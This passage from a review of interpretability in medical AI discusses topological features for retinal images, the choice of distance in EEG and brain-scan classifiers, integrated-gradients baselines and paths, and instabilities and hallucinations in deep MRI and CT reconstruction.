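Images avoid some of these difficulties because a doctor can look at the place where a loop of pixels appears. Ahmed tested topological features on 3,662 photographs of the retina from an Indian eye hospital, of which 1,857 showed diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. Each image gave 800 features, taken from Betti vectors for the pieces and loops in its grey, red, green and blue versions.

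The competing method, the histogram of oriented gradients, records the directions of edges in small squares of the image. It gave 26,244 features. Ahmed trained seven standard classifiers on each set of features, using their default settings. The table shows the average accuracy of three of these classifiers in telling healthy from diseased eyes.

| Classifier | Topological features | Gradient histograms |
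|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 94.18% | 94.29% |
| Support vector machine | 88.97% | 94.05% |
| Logistic regression | 86.43% | 93.97% |

With XGBoost, the two methods perform nearly equally, and topology needs far fewer features. The same holds for grading the disease on a five-step scale, where they reached 74.69% and 74.41%. With logistic regression, which gives each feature a single readable weight, the topological features do much worse. They perform best with a classifier that is hard to interpret, which weakens the case for using them to build transparent models.

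Ahmed gives a topological feature a medical meaning, which the transplant study does not. At a middle level of brightness, an image of a diseased eye contains about 2,200 loops, compared with about 1,000 for a healthy eye. Ahmed takes the difference as a sign of bright lesions, which would indeed appear as holes among darker pixels.

But a healthy retina does not have 1,000 bright lesions, so loops must also come from something else, such as the gaps between vessels, texture or noise. Image size may also affect the loop counts, because they are absolute numbers and the largest photographs have about 50 times as many pixels as the smallest. Ahmed describes shrinking the images to a common size for the gradient histograms, but not for the topological features. If diseased eyes were more often photographed with better cameras, the number of loops would partly depend on the camera, much as the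 chest drain identified treated patients. One could check both possibilities by shrinking all the images to the same size, recounting the loops and comparing their positions with lesions marked by an eye doctor.

### Interpretable by design?

A common claim is that topological models are easier to understand. Singh and Quaia (2025), in *Unraveling the Invisible*, a commentary for radiologists, suggest that in a tumour image the pieces might be distinct areas of tissue, the loops blood vessels and the cavities dead tissue. They say topology provides "mathematically rigorous, interpretable features", but also that radiologists would have to develop new intuitions about how these features relate to patients' outcomes. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a feature isn't yet interpretable to radiologists if they still have to learn what it means.

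Tran-Dinh and colleagues go further and say that topological methods can produce features that are "simultaneously more informative and more interpretable than raw tabular inputs". The entropy of a patient's cavities may well be more informative than the raw inputs in their study, but no doctor would find it easier to interpret than inputs such as kidney failure and days on a ventilator.

The classifier is a separate obstacle to interpretability. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data*, describe the models in their field as more interpretable than traditional black-box networks. Their method turns an image into a field of arrows and splits it into three parts: one without rotation, one without sources or sinks, and a remainder that depends on the overall shape. A convolutional network then makes the diagnosis from all three.

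They tested this on 17 collections of medical images and reported accuracy and AUROC. On retinal images, for example, accuracy rose from 60.8% with the original images to 65.5% with the three parts. This is evidence that the decomposition helps the network, but they did not test whether it helped anyone understand the network's answers, since a reader can know exactly how each input was calculated without knowing how the network combined them.

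A topological model would be easier to explain if a doctor could find the loop in the image, name it, and see how much it contributed to the score. Persistent homology helps locate the loop, provided the software keeps the positions that a Betti vector discards. Naming the loop requires a comparison with anatomy, and measuring its contribution requires an attribution method.

### Scores for atoms, bonds and rings

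*TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) proposes such a method for topological neural networks. These networks work directly on the parts of an object, such as the atoms, bonds and rings of a molecule, rather than on persistence diagrams. Each part exchanges information with its neighbours.

TopoSHAP applies the same rule as SHAP to the parts of a molecule. To remove a part, it sets the part's features to zero, cuts its links to the other parts and leaves it out of the final sum. Trying every order of the parts would usually take too long, so it uses a random sample of orders. A second procedure starts with the whole molecule and repeatedly removes the part that affects the output least, until a small set remains.

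Papillon and Miolane first tested the method on ordinary networks whose only inputs are atoms and bonds, using molecules for which the correct explanation is known. On the task of recognising benzene rings, the atoms in the small set overlapped with the correct ones by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method. On one of the other three tasks, a competitor had a slightly higher average.

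The results were weaker for topological networks, which also take rings as input, and the overlap for benzene fell to 0.51. In the standard set-up, each ring carries the sum of its atoms' features, so a network can still get information about removed atoms from the ring. When the researchers gave every ring and bond the same neutral features, the overlap rose to 0.73.

An explanation with a low overlap can still be correct. In the standard set-up, 97% of the small sets for benzene supported the network's answer more strongly than the chemically correct atoms did. The explanation may have been faithful to a network that had learned something other than the chemist's rule.

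In another test, networks had to distinguish two-sided surfaces, such as a doughnut, from one-sided surfaces, such as a Klein bottle, all made of triangles. One network had an AUROC of 0.79, which fell to 0.51 when the surfaces compared had the same numbers of corners, edges and triangles. It had apparently used these counts as a shortcut, like those in the X-ray classifiers. TopoSHAP showed that the network relied on the triangles but gave them similar scores on both kinds of surface.

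A second network, which also received information about the overall shape, kept an AUROC of 0.79 on the matched surfaces. Papillon and Miolane suspected that this information was the reason, so they gave the first network similar information, and it then outperformed the second.

None of these experiments involved patients. The method could suit medical networks whose parts have names, such as regions of the brain and the connections between them. It would be less useful for the lung-transplant model, because ordinary SHAP could already score all 76 of its features, and a doctor who saw a high score for the number of cavities would still not know what a cavity is.

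### Topology and causes

A loop can have a clear medical meaning without causing anything. A July 2026 framework by Souto and Diamantis sets out how topology can be part of a causal claim. It requires researchers to specify the data, causal assumptions, topological summary and causal question separately, so that they don't use one in place of another.

Their main medical example is hypothetical. Let *Y*¹ be the shape a patient's tumour would have with a treatment and *Y*⁰ its shape without it. Subtracting one shape from the other makes no sense, but one can subtract topological summaries *T*, such as the number of pieces. The effect of the treatment is the difference between the averages:

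$$\mathbb{E}[T(Y^1)]-\mathbb{E}[T(Y^0)].$$

If tumours would have 3 pieces on average with the treatment and 1.2 without it, the effect is 1.8 pieces.

One can also apply topology to the whole population of outcomes. Suppose that all patients score close to 0 on some scale without treatment, while with treatment half score close to −1 and half close to +1. The average stays at 0, and each patient is a single point in both cases, so the first method detects no change. Applying topology to the population shows that one cluster has split into two, which may mean that the treatment helps some patients and harms others.

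Both calculations need the usual assumptions of causal inference. One is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment does not depend on how they would have fared. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients whose tumours are already breaking up, treated tumours will have more pieces even if the drug does nothing. The stability theorem does not prevent this bias, because it limits only the effect of small changes in the data.

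Souto and Diamantis also show why topology alone cannot reveal the direction of a cause. If *X* causes *Y* through a smooth curve with a little noise, the data fill a band with no loop around the curve. The same happens if *Y* causes *X*. If a hidden variable moves both of them around a circle, the data fill a ring, which has one loop. Counting loops separates the ring from the bands but does not show whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*. The ring points to a hidden cause only because nothing else in the example can produce a ring.

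The higher number of cavities among the transplant patients who died is therefore only associated with death, whatever a cavity turns out to represent. To study causation in the same patients, researchers would have to specify an intervention, such as treating rejection earlier, and account for why only some patients received it.

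## Differential and information geometry: how the choice of distance changes explanations of brain data

Many explanations rest on a measure of distance. LIME gives more weight to altered images that are close to the original, and a program that justifies a diagnosis by pointing to similar patients needs a distance to find them. Topology ignores exact distances, so it cannot determine what "close" should mean. Differential geometry deals with distances on curved spaces, and information geometry applies the same tools to probability distributions.

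### Measuring distance on a curved space

A metric is a rule for measuring distance. On a flat sheet of paper one rule works everywhere, but on a curved surface the rule can change from point to point. On a world map with parallel lines of longitude, for example, one degree of longitude stands for about 111 km at the equator and about 56 km at the latitude of Oslo. To find the length of a route, one cuts it into short steps, converts each step by the local rule and adds up the results:

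$$L=\int_0^1\sqrt{\gamma'(t)^{\mathsf T}\,G(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)}\;dt.$$

Here *γ*(*t*) is the position at time *t*, *γ*′(*t*) is the velocity, and the matrix *G* holds the local rule. A geodesic is the shortest route between two points. Long-distance flights roughly follow geodesics, which look curved on a flat map.

### The Fisher information metric

Information geometry treats probability distributions as points in a space. The Fisher information metric measures how easily we can use data to distinguish two nearby distributions.

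Take the voltage at one EEG electrode (EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), and suppose that it varies around zero with a normal distribution of variance *v*. An estimate of *v* from *n* independent measurements has a standard error of about *v*√(2/*n*). A small difference *dv* is therefore easy to detect if *v* is small and hard to detect if *v* is large. Counted in standard errors, it amounts to √*n* · *dv*/(√2 *v*). The Fisher metric leaves out √*n*, which depends only on the amount of data, and gives the step a length of *dv*/(√2 *v*). Adding up the steps from *v*₁ to *v*₂ gives

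$$d(v_1,v_2)=\frac{|\ln(v_2/v_1)|}{\sqrt2}.$$

The distance between variances of 1 and 4 is 0.98, and so is the distance between 4 and 16, although the plain differences are 3 and 12. On this scale, 4 is halfway between 1 and 16, whereas their ordinary average is 8.5. Changing the unit from microvolts to millivolts does not affect the distance, because it multiplies both variances by the same number and so does not change their ratio.

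Distributions with different means follow the same principle. In the formulas of *Fisher information distance* (2012), two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.75 and means 2 apart are as far apart as two with a standard deviation of 1.5 and means 4 apart. The geodesic between two such distributions passes through wider distributions instead of keeping the standard deviation constant. Wider distributions are harder to tell apart, so this route is shorter.

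The best argument for the Fisher metric is a uniqueness theorem. *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) notes that it is the only metric, apart from its scale, with Markov invariance. Roughly, this means that distances stay the same when someone rewrites the data without losing information about the distribution. The theorem doesn't determine which family of distributions describes the data, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether an EEG signal is close enough to a normal distribution.

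### Covariance matrices from EEG

An EEG uses many electrodes, and researchers often summarise a recording by its covariance matrix. The diagonal contains each electrode's variance, and the other entries show how strongly two electrodes rise and fall together. For two recordings with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, both from normal distributions centred on zero, the Fisher distance is

$$d(\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2)=\frac1{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i(\ln\lambda_i)^2},$$

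where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of Σ₁⁻¹Σ₂. Each one is the ratio of the two recordings' variances for some combination of electrodes. With a single electrode, the only eigenvalue is *v*₂/*v*₁, and the formula turns into the one above. Distributions with different means and different covariance matrices are much harder to handle. Lawson, Burrage and Mengersen (2023), in *The Fisher Geometry and Geodesics of the Multivariate Normals, without Differential Geometry*, point out that explicit formulas exist only in special cases.

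EEG researchers usually drop the factor 1/√2 and call the result the affine-invariant distance. The name reflects that the distance does not change when the signals in both recordings are mixed in the same way. This suits EEG well because every electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many sources in the brain.

Suppose there are two sources with a variance of 1 each, and in a later recording the first source's variance is 4. The ratios are 4 and 1, so the affine-invariant distance is ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose that one electrode records the sum of the sources and the other their difference. The covariance matrices become

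$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ratios are still 4 and 1, and the distance is still 1.39. The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries, is instead 3 for the sources and 6 for the electrodes.

*Multiclass Brain-Computer Interface Classification by Riemannian Geometry* (Barachant, Bonnet and colleagues, 2012) used this geometry to recognise imagined movements from EEG, so that a person could control a computer by, for example, thinking of moving a hand. One of its methods, minimum distance to mean, finds the central covariance matrix for each kind of movement and assigns a new recording to the nearest one. The method remains common, according to *Source Data Selection for Brain-Computer Interfaces based on Simple Features* (2024).

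The rule is simple and transparent. The program answered "left hand" because the recording was closer to the left-hand average than to any other. But the distance is a single number for the whole recording, so it doesn't show which part of the brain produced the match. This is partly due to the invariance, which *A Plug&Play P300 BCI Using Information Geometry* (2014) counts as an advantage because researchers don't have to separate the sources. In the example, though, the distance is 1.39 for every possible mixing, so nobody can use it to identify the source that changed.

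In *On the interpretation of linear Riemannian tangent space model parameters in M/EEG*, Kobler, Hirayama and colleagues (2021) describe this limited interpretability as a particular problem when looking for signs of disease. They convert the weights of linear models built on this geometry into patterns over the electrodes and show that these patterns match the true sources under typical assumptions. The explanation therefore requires assumptions about the sources that classification does not need.

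*Using Riemannian geometry for SSVEP-based Brain Computer Interface* (Kalunga, 2015) describes the approach as a way to reduce electronic, electrical and biological variability. But the invariance can cancel a disturbance completely only if it affects both recordings in the same way. If the cap slips between two sessions, for example, the slip affects the distance between the recordings.

### The same scans under two distances

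Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, tested directly whether the choice of distance affects explanations. They used three collections of brain data and built one matrix of correlations for each person:

- MRI scans of 96 people with Alzheimer's disease and 119 controls. The team cut each scan into 549 patches and correlated the brightness patterns of every pair of patches.
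- Functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, from 403 people with autism and 468 controls. The matrices contain the correlations between 116 brain regions over time.
- EEG recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 controls, with correlations between 19 electrodes.

They scaled each matrix so that its diagonal adds up to 1 and then measured the distance between every two people in two ways. Let *A* and *B* be two people's matrices and *λᵢ* the eigenvalues of *A* − *B*, which give the size of the difference along its main directions. In their standard form, the Frobenius distance and the trace distance are

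$$d_F=\sqrt{\sum_{j,k}(a_{jk}-b_{jk})^2}=\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d_T=\frac12\sum_i|\lambda_i|.$$

The Frobenius distance is the entry-by-entry calculation from the EEG example. The trace distance comes from quantum physics, where it measures how well an experiment could distinguish two states.

The Frobenius and trace distances give different weight to differences spread across many directions. Suppose one pair of people differs in two directions, with eigenvalues of 0.1 and −0.1, and another pair differs in eight directions, with four eigenvalues of 0.05 and four of −0.05. The Frobenius distance is 0.14 for both pairs. The trace distance is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

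Neither the Frobenius distance nor the trace distance is the Fisher metric. Both depend on the difference between two matrices, while the Fisher distance depends on ratios. For single variances of 1, 4 and 16, the Frobenius distances between successive values would be 3 and 12, and the trace distances would be half that. The Frobenius and trace distances also treat the space of matrices as flat, so the "geometry" in the paper's title refers to the choice of distance, not to curvature. The Fisher distance would not work on the EEG matrices as they stand, because the team subtracted the average over the electrodes at each moment, which makes the 19 signals add up to zero. One combination of electrodes then has no variance, and the logarithm in the formula becomes infinite.

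For each of the two distances, Amoroso and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a new person with people in the training set, on the same matrices. The similarity of two people at distance *d* is exp(−*cd*²), where *c* is a constant, so those nearby have the most influence. To explain the results, the team suppressed one patch, region or electrode at a time in a new person's matrix, recomputed the person's distances to the training set and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. They ranked the importance of the patches, regions or electrodes by the average change over all the people, and separately by the difference between the average change in patients and in controls.

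| Measure | MRI | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC with Frobenius distance | 0.825 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| AUROC with trace distance | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.688 |
| Overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.586 | 0.228 | 0.751 |
| Rank correlation of importance | 0.779 | 0.664 | 0.842 |
| Rank correlation of patient–control differences | 0.466 | 0.615 | 0.753 |

The AUROCs differ by no more than 0.01. They are about the same as those of linear classifiers given the matrix entries directly (0.831, 0.711 and 0.703), so neither distance improved prediction.

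The lists of nearest neighbours differ much more. Their overlap is the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On fMRI, it ranged from 0.20 for lists of five to 0.28 for lists of 30. For lists of ten it was 0.228, which means the two lists typically share about four people. The high figures for EEG partly reflect the small number of participants, since even random lists of 30 drawn from 64 people would overlap by about 0.3.

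If a doctor were given a list of similar people to explain an autism classification, switching to the other distance would therefore change most of the names on the list. Neither list would be a good explanation, because two people with the same diagnosis were closer together than two people with different diagnoses only 50% to 53% of the time across all three data sets and both distances.

Classifiers with equal AUROCs can also disagree about individuals. In a follow-up with a simpler form of cross-validation, the two classifiers gave the same label to 95.3% of people on MRI and 86.7% on fMRI. In the autism fMRI data, the label therefore depended on the choice of distance for about 116 of the 871 people.

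On MRI, several of the same patches ranked near the top under both distances, but the correlation for patient–control differences was 0.466, so the two distances led to quite different explanations of what separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people.

Amoroso and colleagues suggest that the different neighbourhoods are a plausible reason for the different explanations, but their results don't show a simple link. The overlap of neighbours was far lower on fMRI than on MRI, yet the rankings of patient–control differences agreed better on fMRI. When the team kept a random 10% of the fMRI regions, the overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.56, but the correlation between the importance rankings fell from 0.63 to 0.51, and the correlation for patient–control differences fell from 0.58 to 0.32. The AUROC also fell below 0.6, so there was little left to explain. On MRI, the rankings agreed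 slightly better after a moderate reduction and worse after a drastic one. The team concludes that the outcome depends jointly on the distance, the number of regions and the strength of the signal.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the distance. The confidence intervals for the rankings come from resampling patches and regions, not patients, so they don't show how much a ranking would change with other participants. Training two classifiers with the same distance on different halves of the patients would be a useful control. If their rankings correlated at only about 0.5, the MRI figure of 0.466 would be weak evidence that the choice of distance changes the ranking. The calculation was exact for the Frobenius distance but approximate for the trace distance, although a check on MRI found strong agreement between the approximate and exact rankings.

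Even if the distance accounts for the whole difference between the two rankings, neither has to be wrong. The distance is part of each classifier, so the rankings explain two different models, and each may be faithful to its own. But if they are read as lists of the brain areas that Alzheimer's disease affects, they contradict each other, and the AUROC gives no reason to prefer either.

### Integrated gradients and the path from a black image

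A network that classifies scans usually does not define a distance between patients. Anyone explaining the network therefore has to choose one, and different choices can give different explanations of the same model.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, is a feature attribution method with this problem. It begins with a baseline, an image that is supposed to contain no information, such as a black one. It turns the baseline gradually into the patient's scan and measures at each stage how sensitive the model's output is to each pixel. The score of pixel *i* is

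$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt,$$

where *x* is the scan, *b* the baseline and *F* the model's output. The scores of all the pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), a property called completeness.

The images *b* + *t*(*x* − *b*) lie on a straight line, so all the pixels change in step. The intermediate images are darkened copies of the scan if the baseline is black, and show two chests superimposed if it is another patient's chest X-ray. No patient could have such an X-ray, and the training data contained none, so the network's responses to these images may be erratic, but they still count towards the scores.

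The path matters even when the model is as simple as *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, which is high only if two features are both present. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the patient (1, 1). On the straight line, the features rise together and each gets a score of 1/2. But suppose that in real patients the second feature lags behind the first, so that *x*₂ = *x*₁². Along this curve, the scores are

$$\int_0^1 s^2\,ds=\tfrac13\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1 s\cdot 2s\,ds=\tfrac23.$$

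Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so completeness gives no reason to choose between them.

Manifold integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a curve through realistic images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, find the curve with a variational autoencoder, which Pawlowski and colleagues also used for counterfactual brain scans. Decoding a path through its short codes gives a series of images. The metric on the codes is

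$$G=J^{\mathsf T}J,$$

where *J* contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. The length of a step in the code is therefore the amount by which the image changes. The geodesic takes the image from the baseline to the target with as little total change as possible, while every stage remains something the decoder can draw. The method then adds up the classifier's sensitivity along this curve.

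Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of pets and flowers. For the pets, the largest change in the explanation after a small change in the photograph was 0.17, compared with 0.87 for the straight line. Infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the model's output when the input is altered, fell from 7.65 to 1.86. The explanations were also more robust to images manipulated to distort them, which the next section covers.

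These are large improvements, but the set-up was favourable. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the photographs, whereas a hospital's classifier is usually trained on original scans and might react differently to reconstructed ones. If the autoencoder smooths away a small nodule, the explanation cannot mark it. The curve also started from an all-black or all-white image. An autoencoder trained on pet photographs cannot normally produce one, and such images counted as realistic only because the team had added them to the training data.

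### Tests on medical images

The evidence from medical images concerns the idea behind the manifold method more than the method itself. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Akata and colleagues (2022) included X-rays of pneumonia and photographs of diabetic retinopathy among their data sets. For each image, they estimated the tangent space, the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay realistic. The more closely a heat map followed these directions, the more structured and explanatory it tended to be. Maps from integrated gradients followed them more closely than the raw sensitivities did.

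Akata and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should aim for this alignment, but that advice could backfire in an audit. They also found that a network can generalise well and still be sensitive to unrealistic changes. An auditor may want to know about this sensitivity, and a method that filters out such changes gives a clearer picture by omitting it.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines the baseline instead, using chest X-rays that showed pneumothorax, brain MRI scans, and manometry recordings, which show the pressure along the oesophagus as an image. The argument is based on the factor *x_i* − *b_i* in the formula. The air in a pneumothorax looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline this factor is close to zero and these pixels get almost no score, however much the model relies on them.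 The factor does not suppress the scores of bright pixels, such as those of a chest drain, in this way.

They propose using a generated counterfactual that shows the same patient without the disease as the baseline. To compare methods, they calculate the share of the total score that falls outside the area marked as diseased.

| Method | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a black image | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
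| Guided integrated gradients, which adapts the path to the model | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Straight line from a healthy version made by an autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Straight line from a healthy version made by a diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Adapting the path made no visible difference, while a better starting image helped on all three data sets. A straight line between two similar, realistic images probably stays close to realistic images, so a curved path has less to correct. But Geiger and colleagues left manifold integrated gradients out of their main comparison, and Zaher and colleagues used no medical images, so neither study shows whether a curved path would help on scans.

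This is also a measure of plausibility, so it would penalise a map that correctly showed a classifier's reliance on chest drains. Geiger and colleagues noticed a related problem when they removed pixels in order of importance. A map restricted to the diseased area should have done best in this test, but it didn't consistently. They suggest that the classifier may use information from outside that area, or that the altered images may have disrupted its predictions. They then set the removal tests aside as a measure of medically meaningful explanations, although an auditor would want to follow up the first possibility.

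A counterfactual baseline can hide a shortcut. If the healthy version of an X-ray keeps the drain, the drain's pixels are the same in both images and score zero. A classifier that relies on the drain will give nearly the same output for both, so the scores will add up to very little. That small total would be a useful warning, but a heat map that stretches its colours to fill the whole scale doesn't show it.

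### Whether geometry removes the arbitrary choice

The manifold method requires choosing a metric instead of a path. Zaher and colleagues derive the metric from a generative model of the data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) derives it from the classifier itself, so it needs no generative model. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the scores satisfy an additional condition exactly when the path is a geodesic of this metric. The classifier's metric is therefore a good choice for someone who wants that condition, while the generative model's metric is a good choice if the goal is realistic images. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists further variants, including one that chooses the baseline so that the explanation follows the tangent space.

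Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, try to settle the matter with the Fisher metric. They measure distances between the model's predictions instead of between images. For two lists of class probabilities *p* and *q*, the Fisher distance is

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\Big(\sum_c\sqrt{p_c\,q_c}\Big).$$

With two classes, a fall in the leading probability from 99% to 90% has a length of 0.44, while one from 59% to 50% has a length of 0.18. Their method starts from the original image and changes it step by step, so that the prediction approximately follows a geodesic towards equal probabilities for all classes. The resulting image replaces the black image. They call the geometry canonical, not a "tunable design choice", because of the uniqueness theorem.

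That is true of the metric on the predictions, but many different images can lead to the same prediction. To choose among them, the method also limits how far the pixels may move in one step and favours smooth changes. In tests on everyday photographs, these two settings had the strongest influence on the results, and the version with the Fisher metric but no smoothing scored worse. Martino and Tschiatschek describe the end point and the grouping of classes as explicit design choices. The end point would need some thought in medicine, because equal probabilities for "disease" and "no disease" are hardly a neutral prediction if one patient in a hundred has the disease.

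Another option is to avoid an invented space. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) deals with genetic data, where a straight line also passes through combinations that nobody has. It points out that the quality of a generative model limits any explanation based on it. It instead builds the path from the genotypes of people in the study, so the explanation depends on who took part.

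Geometry therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with another more often than it eliminates the choice, but some choices are better justified than others. The affine-invariant distance suits EEG because electrodes record mixtures of signals, and researchers can check whether the mixing stayed the same. No comparable medical fact favours the Frobenius distance over the trace distance for the Alzheimer's scans. Amoroso and colleagues recommend that researchers report the geometry along with the model. Researchers could also compute an explanation under several reasonable metrics and trust only the findings that recur, although the explanations may agree because all the models learned the same shortcut.

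More testing of a finished model will not always settle the question. In the example with *F* = *x*₁*x*₂, the straight line gave the features 1/2 each, and the curve gave them 1/3 and 2/3. Setting either feature to zero brings the output to zero, so this test shows no difference between the features. The curve's scores are unequal because they show how the output would build up if the features grew as they do in patients, and that growth pattern isn't part of the model. The straight line's scores show how the output would build up if both features grew at the same rate. Both sets of scores are correct, but a doctor who sees only the numbers cannot tell which path was used to calculate them.

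## Stability theory: scan reconstruction and unstable heat maps

A function is stable if a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output. In medical AI, researchers have studied stability mainly in programs that turn a scanner's measurements into an image and in methods that turn a prediction into a heat map. In both cases, they have found that some input changes too small to see produce a very different result.

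### Lipschitz constants and Lyapunov functions

The Lipschitz constant, which Spannaus and colleagues used to compare explanations of their cancer-report classifier, is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*² for inputs between 0 and 10:

- From 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21, which is a ratio of 2.1.
- From 9.9 to 10, the output rises by 1.99, which is a ratio of 19.9.

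The ratio of output change to input change is at most 20 for any two inputs in this range, so the constant is 20, and an input error of 0.1 can change the output by at most 2. The stability theorem for persistence diagrams gives a bound of this kind.

Stability has another meaning for a system that changes over time, such as a patient's blood sugar controlled by an insulin pump. Such a system is stable if it stays close to its resting state after a small disturbance. Finding a Lyapunov function proves this. It is a quantity that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. If the blood sugar's distance from its target halves every hour, from 4 to 2 to 1, the square of the distance is a Lyapunov function, because it falls from 16 to 4 to 1.

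The results on scans and heat maps all concern the first kind of stability. A diagnostic classifier processes each scan once, so there is no ongoing process for a Lyapunov function to describe. A Lyapunov function would suit a program that keeps adjusting a treatment for blood sugar, but it would show that the blood sugar settles, not why the program set a particular dose. It is unclear whether anyone has used one to explain a medical model.

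### Six networks that reconstruct scans

An MRI scanner measures how strongly various wave patterns are present in a slice of the body, and a program computes the image from these measurements. If *x* is the image and *A* stands for what the scanner does, the measurements are *y* = *Ax*. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan but leaves gaps in the data. A neural network can learn from earlier scans how to fill them.

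Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks, four for MRI and two for CT. For a given image, their algorithm looked for a change *r* such that

$$\lVert f(Ax+Ar)-f(Ax)\rVert\ \text{is large while}\ \lVert r\rVert\ \text{is small},$$

where *f* is the network. It started from a random change and adjusted it step by step to make the reconstruction worse, with a penalty on the size of *r*. In a second test, the team added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images, as stand-ins for details such as a small tumour. In a third, they varied the number of measurements.

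| Network and training images | Tiny changes | Added symbols or letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI (heart MRI) | severe artefacts | preserved | better image |
| AUTOMAP (brain MRI) | severe artefacts | preserved | not possible |
| MRI-VN (knee MRI) | severe artefacts | partly lost | no improvement |
| DAGAN (brain MRI) | not shown | badly blurred | worse image |
| Med 50 (CT) | moderately unstable, with severe artefacts | not shown | worse image |
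| Ell 50 (CT, trained on ellipses only) | not shown | vanished | much worse image |

The smallest change for Deep MRI was arguably the most dangerous, because it was invisible but caused an artefact that looked like something that could really be in the body. Larger changes, still almost invisible, distorted the image so badly that any doctor would reject it. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain scan faded and then disappeared as the change grew, while the rest of the image looked as if it had ordinary scanner noise.

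The third test matters in practice because some MRI machines let the user choose the number of measurements for each scan, and most of these networks would need retraining for each setting.

All the harmful changes came from a deliberate search for the worst case, so they might never occur in a hospital. Antun and colleagues left this question open in their 2019 preprint. For the published version, they added random noise a quarter as large as the harmful change to the Deep MRI example, and the artefact remained. They infer that harmful changes fill a region around the worst one, so natural disturbances have some chance of landing in it. They acknowledge that this chance is difficult to estimate. It could be minute, because a small region takes up very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

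### Two bodies with almost the same measurements

Suppose a body consists of two points with densities *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the scanner measures their sum and 1% of their difference. A healthy body with densities (1, 1) gives the measurements (2, 0). A body with a tumour, with densities (2, 0), gives the measurements (2, 0.02). The bodies are 1.41 apart, but their measurements are only 0.02 apart.

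A network that reconstructs both bodies with an error of at most 0.05 must return two images at least 1.31 apart. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 1.31/0.02, or about 66, and noise of 0.02 can make a tumour appear or vanish. In general, if the error is at most *δ* for two bodies *x* and *x*′, then

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert-2\delta}{\lVert Ax-Ax'\rVert}.$$

This inequality holds however the network is trained. If two different bodies give nearly the same measurements, the network must either be unstable or reconstruct at least one of them incorrectly.

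Now suppose that the scanner measures only the sum. Both bodies then give a measurement of 2, and their difference lies in the *kernel* of *A*, the set of changes that have no effect on the measurements. Any method returns a single image for a measurement of 2, so if that image shows the tumour perfectly, the healthy patient's image shows a tumour too. The best compromise is the image halfway between the two true images, which is wrong by 0.71 for both patients. The kernel of a real scanner is huge. Deep MRI uses about a third of the full set of measurements, which leaves about two thirds of the image's dimensions undetermined.

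Gottschling, Antun and colleagues develop this argument in *The Troublesome Kernel*, posted in 2020 and published in *SIAM Review* in 2025. They prove that a method that performs too well on a single image can transfer a detail from it to another patient's image, creating a hallucination, a false feature that looks realistic. If a method performs too well on two or more images, it can hallucinate or be unstable. They also prove that these failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

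Their results apply to any reconstruction method, including those without neural networks. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* makes the underlying point that sparse measurements generally do not determine the image, even without noise, so every method has to add assumptions. A common classical assumption is that a few simple components, such as smooth areas and sharp edges, are enough to describe the image. Methods that use this assumption often have stability guarantees, but only for images that fit it.

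In the 2020 tests, the changes that ruined the networks' images barely affected a classical method of this type. But the comparison favored the classical method, because the algorithm had looked only for changes that would harm the network. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, reports a reply by Darestani and colleagues, who found that classical methods are also sensitive to such problems and that the networks were more robust. The 2020 tests therefore show that the networks have weaknesses of their own, but not that the older methods are safe.

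Some recent work tries to calculate the size of the unavoidable error. *Average kernel sizes*, a 2025 paper by Gottschling and colleagues, gives computable accuracy bounds. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), which cites it, covers the limits on avoiding hallucinations and provable ways to assess them.

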